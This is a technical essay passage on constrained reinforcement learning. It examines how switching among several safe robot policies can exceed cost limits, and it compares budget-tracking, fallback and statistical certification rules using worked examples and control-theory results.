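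This restriction weakens the guarantee on reward. Values add up over switches as costs do, and no switch lowers the value, so the composite earns at least as much as the best source policy that complies from the start. But this does not hold from every later state. From M the robot earns only a further 1, although source 2 would earn 5. The composite can earn more than its first policy only through switches that raise the reward without raising the cost. Suppose a third source policy drives slowly to M and then takes a service lift to the goal, for a reward of 3 and no cost. A robot that reaches M with source 1 can switch to it and finish with a reward of 8 at a cost of 2.

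The robot also has to remember which policy it is following, because the current state alone doesn't determine its action. In the loop, it leaves A if the episode began there, but stops at A if it has just come from B with source 2.

The same proof covers actions that no source policy takes. The robot may take action $a$ and then follow source $j$ if $C_j(s,a)\le C_i(s)$, where $d$ replaces $C_i(s)$ at the first step. In the single decision between a, b and c, this condition excludes c when the limit is 0, provided someone has measured its cost.

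If each cost estimate may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, a switch that seems to add no cost may add as much as $2\epsilon$, and the discounted total may grow by $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. In the earlier version of the loop where each trip adds a cost of 0.05 but appears to add none, the robot would still shuttle forever. Requiring the estimated cost to fall by at least $2\epsilon$ before any switch makes the proof valid again, but it also blocks some harmless switches.

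A limit on the probability of failure carries over in the same way if the robot compares failure probabilities instead of costs. If each trip has a 1% chance of collision, the robot makes one trip and stops, so its risk is 1%.

### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers have studied a closely related problem for decades. To prove that a system settles down, they often find a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the rest point that, like the energy of a damped pendulum, never rises while the system runs. A source policy's cost-to-go similarly falls as the policy incurs costs, but a switch can raise either quantity.

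TalTech's *Lecture6 Stability of Hybrid Systems* gives the standard example, under the heading "Stable + Stable = Unstable". The state is a pair of numbers $x=(x_1,x_2)$ that changes at the rate $A_1x$ or $A_2x$, where

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&10\\-100&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&100\\-10&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each system alone spirals in to the origin. The switching rule uses $A_1$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs and $A_2$ when they have the same sign. Both spirals are long and thin, and this rule follows each one only where it moves away from the origin. From $(1,0)$ the state moves to about $(0,-3)$, then $(-9,0)$, then $(0,27)$, tripling its distance from the origin with every quarter turn. Swapping the two regions makes the distance shrink to about 30% of its previous value with every quarter turn.

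*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) divides the subject into three problems: stability under arbitrary switching, stability under useful classes of switching, and constructing switching rules that stabilise the system.

The usual way to certify a system under arbitrary switching is to find a single Lyapunov function that none of its modes (the systems being switched between) increases. Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of switched systems*, give an algebraic condition on the matrices of linear systems under which the systems share such a function. The simplest case is matrices whose product is the same in either order.

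Reinforcement learning has used this idea for some time. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) credits the earliest work combining the two fields to Perkins and colleagues, who designed several controllers with Lyapunov functions and let a learning agent decide when to switch between them. The safety guarantee held for any switching policy the agent tried. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) proves a similar result for drones. All modes share one Lyapunov function, and if the drone starts where that function is below a certain level, no sequence of switches can take its tracking error outside the permitted range.

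The counterpart for a cost limit is a single function $U\ge0$ that satisfies, for every source policy $i$ and every state $s$,

$$c(s,\pi_i(s))+\gamma\,E[U(S')]\le U(s).$$

Adding up the steps shows that any composite of source actions has a cost of at most $U(s_0)$, without monitoring or memory. On a shared safe set, $U$ is 0. But $U$ must cover the worst switching. In the loop it must satisfy $U(A)\ge1+0.9\,U(B)$ and $U(B)\ge1+0.9\,U(A)$, so it is at least 10 at both depots, and the designer learns nothing useful.

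Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, lets each mode have its own Lyapunov function. Whenever the system returns to a mode, the value of that mode's function must be no higher than when the system last left that mode. This condition does not apply to a mode's first use. Branicky proves that the system is then stable, meaning that it stays as close to the rest point as required if it starts close enough.

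This condition is too weak for a cost limit. In the loop, the robot could leave A with source 1, switch to source 2 at B and go back to A. The condition would stop it only there, because source 1's cost-to-go was 0 when the robot left that policy and is now 1. The total cost is 1.9, against a limit of 1. In general, each of $n$ source policies can add a cost of up to $d$ once, so the total can reach $nd$. The ten-stretch crossing reaches this total because the robot first uses each policy on the stretch where that policy drives fast. Branicky's proof deals with the same accumulation by starting the system inside a series of ever smaller circles, one for each mode. A designer could likewise certify each source policy to a limit of $d/n$.

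*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies linear systems whose dynamics the controller has to learn, and its comparison is closer to the rule on cost-to-go. The proof compares the old mode's function just before a switch with the new mode's function just after it, in the same state. The equation that defines these functions also gives a linear controller's total quadratic cost, so the two values are costs-to-go.

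Another common remedy is a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time, which lecture notes by Peet list among the standard restrictions. It works for stability because each mode shrinks the state while it runs and can make up for the jump at the last switch. Cost that has already been incurred doesn't shrink, but with discounting, a dwell time still limits the total. If every source policy has a cost-to-go of at most $d$ everywhere and the robot keeps each one for at least $\tau$ steps, its discounted cost is at most $d/(1-\gamma^\tau)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=10$, that is about $1.54d$. Without discounting, a dwell time only makes cost build up more slowly. On the ten-stretch crossing, a robot that keeps each policy for two stretches can still drive fast on five of the ten, at a cost of 10 against a limit of 2.

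### Tracking the remaining budget

The rule on cost-to-go leaves unused any part of the limit that the first policy didn't need. In the loop with a limit of 3, the robot still stops after one trip. To use the rest of the limit, the robot needs to keep a running total of its cost so far.

Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. It starts at $d$, and after each step

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

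The division by $\gamma$ reflects the discount. With $\gamma=0.9$, a hazardous step one step later counts only 90% as much, so the same budget buys more of it. Sootla and colleagues train a policy that takes $z$ as an input. With a library, the designer can instead leave the source policies alone and use $z$ only in the switching rule. The robot may take action $a$ and plan to follow source $j$ if

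$$C_j(s,a)\le z .$$

It takes the permitted action with the highest reward score.

If transitions are deterministic, the robot can always continue with source $j$. The cost $C_j(s,a)$ is $c(s,a)+\gamma\,C_j(s')$, so if it is at most $z$, then $C_j(s')$ is at most the next budget, $(z-c(s,a))/\gamma$. The budget therefore never falls below zero, and the total cost never exceeds $d$.

In the loop with a limit of 1, the robot makes one trip and stops. With a limit of 3, it has 2.22 left after the first trip, 1.36 after the second and 0.40 after the third, which is too little for another trip. It makes three trips, and its reward and cost are both 2.71. A fourth trip would have raised the cost to 3.44.

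As before, the composite earns at least as much as any source policy that fits within the limit from the start. The robot has to measure its costs as they arise, which may need a sensor that the source policies never used. If each cost estimate may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the designer can require a margin of $\epsilon$ when the robot changes its plan and always let it continue with its current plan. The earlier test still covers that plan, so in a deterministic environment the errors don't build up.

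### Why the budget fails when costs depend on luck

The proof fails if chance affects the cost. Suppose the first fast stretch of the crossing leads through a hall that is equally likely to be empty or crowded. Driving through it costs 0 if it is empty and 4 if it is crowded, and the robot can't tell in advance which it will be. The second fast stretch still costs 2, and the limit on expected cost remains 2. Both source policies have an expected cost of 2, so both comply.

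Suppose the robot starts with source 1 and drives fast. If the hall is empty, it arrives at M with its whole budget of 2 intact. Source 2's fast stretch fits, so the robot drives fast again and spends 2. If the hall is crowded, it has spent 4 and drives slowly from there on. The expected cost is

$$0.5\times2+0.5\times4=3,$$

which is one and a half times the limit.

Source 1 complies on average because its journeys below the limit offset those above it. The robot uses up the margin from the journeys below the limit, so nothing offsets the others. The inherited limit of Chong and colleagues rules this out. It must satisfy $0.5\times4+0.5\times L=2$, so a robot that finds the hall empty should have $L=0$ left, not 2.

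Rarer and larger costs make the error much worse. Suppose each trip in the loop has a 1% chance of a collision, which costs 1, and otherwise costs nothing. Collisions count in full, and the limit is 0.01. Each source policy complies. The robot's budget stays at exactly 0.01 as long as it hasn't collided. That is enough for another trip, so it keeps going until it collides. Over 100 trips its expected cost is 0.63, which is 63 times the limit.

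If the limit must hold in every episode instead of on average, the designer can replace the expected cost $C_j(s,a)$ with the highest cost that could occur. The proof for deterministic transitions then also works for random ones. Sootla and colleagues consider both kinds of limit, and a record of actual costs suits the per-episode kind. Using the highest possible cost can greatly reduce reward. In the crossing, driving through the hall might incur a cost of 4, so the robot could never do it under a limit of 2.

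For a limit on expected cost, the robot can keep a budget based on forecasts instead of actual costs. Suppose it has budget $z$, takes action $a$ and plans to follow source $j$. The unused part is $u=z-C_j(s,a)$. At the next state $S'$, set

$$z'=C_j(S')+\frac{u}{\gamma}.$$

Averaging over the possible next states gives $c(s,a)+\gamma\,E[z']=C_j(s,a)+u=z$, so the expected cost of the step plus the discounted expected budget after it equals the old budget. The budget starts at $d$ and is never negative, so the expected total cost is at most $d$. Following source $j$ always fits within $z'$, so again the robot always has an allowed option.

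In a deterministic environment the two budgets are identical, and the robot in the loop still makes three trips under a limit of 3. In the crossing with the hall, the robot's forecast budget at M is 0 whether or not the hall was crowded. It drives slowly from M, and the expected cost is 2. To do this, the robot needs cost estimates that are right on average in each state it may reach, and it must remember its plan as well as its budget.

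### Falling back on a trusted policy

A designer may trust only one policy and know little about the cost of the others. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a method for this case, called SOOPER. It is meant for an agent that is still learning how its environment works. The agent has a cautious policy, from old data or a simulator, that keeps within the limit. It follows a more ambitious policy as long as

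$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,\hat C(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $\hat C(s_t,a_t)$ is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. When the test fails, the cautious policy takes over. The proof assumes that it keeps control for the rest of the episode.

A penalty makes the prediction more pessimistic wherever the learned model is uncertain, so the agent falls back earlier in unfamiliar states. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the agent can go further before falling back.

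GPI can supply the ambitious policy. The designer then needs cost estimates only for the trusted policy, including after actions it wouldn't take. In the loop with a limit of 1 and source 1 as the trusted policy, the first trip brings the predicted total to exactly 1. The robot falls back at once, and source 1 makes the one permitted trip. With source 2 as the trusted policy, the robot stops at A and earns nothing. So the choice of trusted policy can determine how much of the limit the robot can use.

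Wendl and colleagues reduce the loss in reward during training. Their agent learns in a simulated environment where the episode ends whenever the fallback would take over, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more. A GPI composite isn't trained this way, so it approaches the limit and then follows the trusted policy to the end, even if another source policy would earn more without exceeding the limit.

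Dividing the test by $\gamma^t$ gives $\hat C(s_t,a_t)<z_t$, the test on the remaining budget with the trusted policy as the only permitted continuation. It works for the same reason when transitions are deterministic, and it should fail in the same way when they are random. However, Wendl and colleagues state a theorem that, for random transitions, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode as long as the learned model's error bounds hold.

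The crossing with the hall appears to contradict the theorem. Here the limit is raised to 2.1, because the test requires a total strictly below the limit, and the trusted policy drives slowly throughout at zero cost. At the start the predicted total is 2, so the robot drives fast. If the hall was empty, the predicted total at M is 0 + 2 = 2, and the robot drives fast again. If the hall was crowded, the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, so it falls back to the trusted policy. The robot follows the test at every step, but its expected cost is 3, which exceeds the limit.

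The gap in the proof is that it treats the time of fallback as the same in every episode. Wendl and colleagues first show that at each step the cost so far, plus the expected cost of falling back next, is below $d$. Then, for an agent that falls back at some step $t$, they bound the expected cost of the whole episode by the quantity tested at step $t-1$. This bound would hold if $t$ were fixed. A robot that always fell back at M, for example, would have an expected cost of 2. But this robot falls back at M only when it has already incurred a cost of 4, and when it has incurred none, it commits to incurring a cost of 2.

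The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, smooth costs and a discount factor below 1, whereas the example uses a coin toss and no discounting. A smoothed version of the example should fail too, since an expected cost of 3 is far above 2.1. The forecast budget would fix the rule, because it compares each new commitment with the previous forecast rather than the original limit.

SOOPER outperformed the other methods on both safety and reward in two sets of simulated tasks, and Wendl and colleagues also ran it on real hardware. The gap in the proof may matter little where chance has little effect on cost, and the uncertainty penalty adds a further margin. The gap would matter most for rare, severe accidents.

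The table compares the rules on two of the examples. In the loop, source 1 is the trusted policy. In the crossing, the robot starts with source 1 under every rule except the fallback rule. Under that rule, GPI proposes the actions, and the trusted policy is one that drives slowly throughout.

| Rule | What the robot must remember | Cost in the loop, limit 3 | Expected cost in the crossing with the hall, limit 2.1 |
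|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | nothing | 10 | 4 |
| Cost-to-go may not rise | its current policy | 1 | 2 |
| Remaining budget | its cost so far | 2.71 | 3 |
| Forecast budget | its current plan and budget | 2.71 | 2 |
| Trusted fallback | its cost so far and whether it has fallen back | 2.71 | 3 |

### Certifying the composite itself

The designer can also leave the switching rule alone and evaluate the composite like any other policy. In an environment with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, its cost-to-go solves one linear equation per state:

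$$C^\pi(s)=c(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,\pi(s))\,C^\pi(s').$$

The loop has two unknowns, and the solution is 10 at both depots. This check needs no assumption about the source policies and loses no reward when the composite passes. But it doesn't show how to fix a composite that fails, and the designer has to repeat it whenever the weights or the library change, which gives up some of the speed that made GPI attractive.

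*Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition* (Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2026) describes Safe-Comp, a method that learns a direct policy and a safe policy for each skill. After combining the skills, Safe-Comp follows the direct version from every state and substitutes the safe policy's action wherever the next step would enter a forbidden region or return to a state already visited on that path. In one test with nine rooms, the resulting route took 28 steps, compared with 30 for the safe policy and 25 for the shortest permitted route.

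The check for repeated states is meant to ensure that the agent reaches its goal, but it would also catch the loop. It would miss the crossing, where the robot never repeats a state or enters a region that is forbidden outright. Safe-Comp also requires deterministic transitions, because a single run from each state then shows everything that can happen.

When exact evaluation is impractical, an alternative is to use the horizon models that Thakoor and colleagues use for fixed sequences of source policies. Each model generates states that one source policy is likely to reach after a random number of steps. To evaluate a policy that follows source 1 and later switches to source 2, they draw a state from the first model, take source 2's action there and draw another state from the second model. If the models are exact, a weighted average of the rewards in such states is an unbiased estimate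 of the switching policy's value. Replacing the rewards with safety costs in the same samples would give an estimate of the policy's expected cost.

A designer could evaluate every sequence of up to three source policies in this way, discard those that exceed the limit and run the most rewarding of the rest. With four source policies, there are 64 sequences of length three. In the loop with a limit of 3, one sequence follows source 1 for one step, source 2 for one step and then source 1 to the end. It makes three trips at a cost of 2.71, the same as the budget rules. The robot has to run the chosen sequence without applying GPI again. Errors in the models also carry over to the cost estimates.

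### Testing a switched policy

A designer without a reliable model can run the composite and count failures. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, do this for a simulated car that must overtake another vehicle while avoiding oncoming traffic. The basic controller drives straight ahead regardless of other vehicles, and it crashes or leaves the road in 46% of trials.

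A safety filter monitors the controller and takes over when the next state looks too dangerous. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters that differed only in their random starting point. Each consists of a safe driving policy and an estimate of the smallest margin from danger that this policy will allow. To correct for overconfidence, they used a statistical technique called conformal prediction. They compared the estimates with the margins each safe policy achieved from 10,000 states, and lowered each filter's estimates according to its errors.

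When all five filters rate the next state as unsafe, the car has to choose one of the safe policies. It can pick the one with the best estimated margin and stay with it until the basic controller looks safe again, or it can choose again at every step. With one setting of the correction, 50 trials gave these rates of failure:

| Filters in use | Best single filter | Choosing again at every step | Staying with one filter |
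|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 to 3 | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 1 to 4 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 1 to 5 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

In each row, choosing a filter again at every step did at least as well as staying with one, and Tabbara and colleagues found the same general pattern in success rates across other settings. They suggest the car can get out of danger faster when it isn't tied to one policy. The differences are small. In the last row, the failure rates of 4% and 6% correspond to two and three failures. The best single filter did even better, although the text describes the full ensemble as matching it.

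So switching at every step can improve safety when the robot compares the policies on safety. If the margins were exact and the car followed the policy with the best margin in its current state, then by the max-following argument the composite's smallest margin would be at least as large as the best policy's. The proof works for the smallest margin along a path as well as for a sum of rewards, because raising the margin from the next state never lowers the margin from the current state. In the experiment the margins were estimates, which may be why the ensemble didn't match its best member.

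The second filter shows how such estimates can go wrong. It received the largest correction, so it took over earliest, often while the other vehicles were still far away. Its safe policy had rarely trained in such states, and the car failed in 22% of trials. Tabbara and colleagues note that they computed the correction from states collected under a different switching rule than the one they deployed, so the statistical guarantee on the corrected margins may not hold for the deployed car.

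They therefore certify the switched policy separately. They fix the switching rule, run the policy from $N$ new starting states drawn as they would be in use, and count the $k$ runs with a failure. They then model the probability that the policy stays safe with a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$, which narrows as $N$ grows. Two failures in 50 runs support a claim of about 88% safety at 95% confidence. Claiming 99% safety at the same confidence would take 299 runs without a failure. A single source policy would need the same number, but the runs here also test the switches that the composite makes.

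Checking a limit on average cost takes more data if costs vary widely. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to 10, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires about 600 runs to show with 95% confidence that the true average is at most 0.5 above the measured one. The engineer has to repeat the runs for each new composite or mix of starting states.
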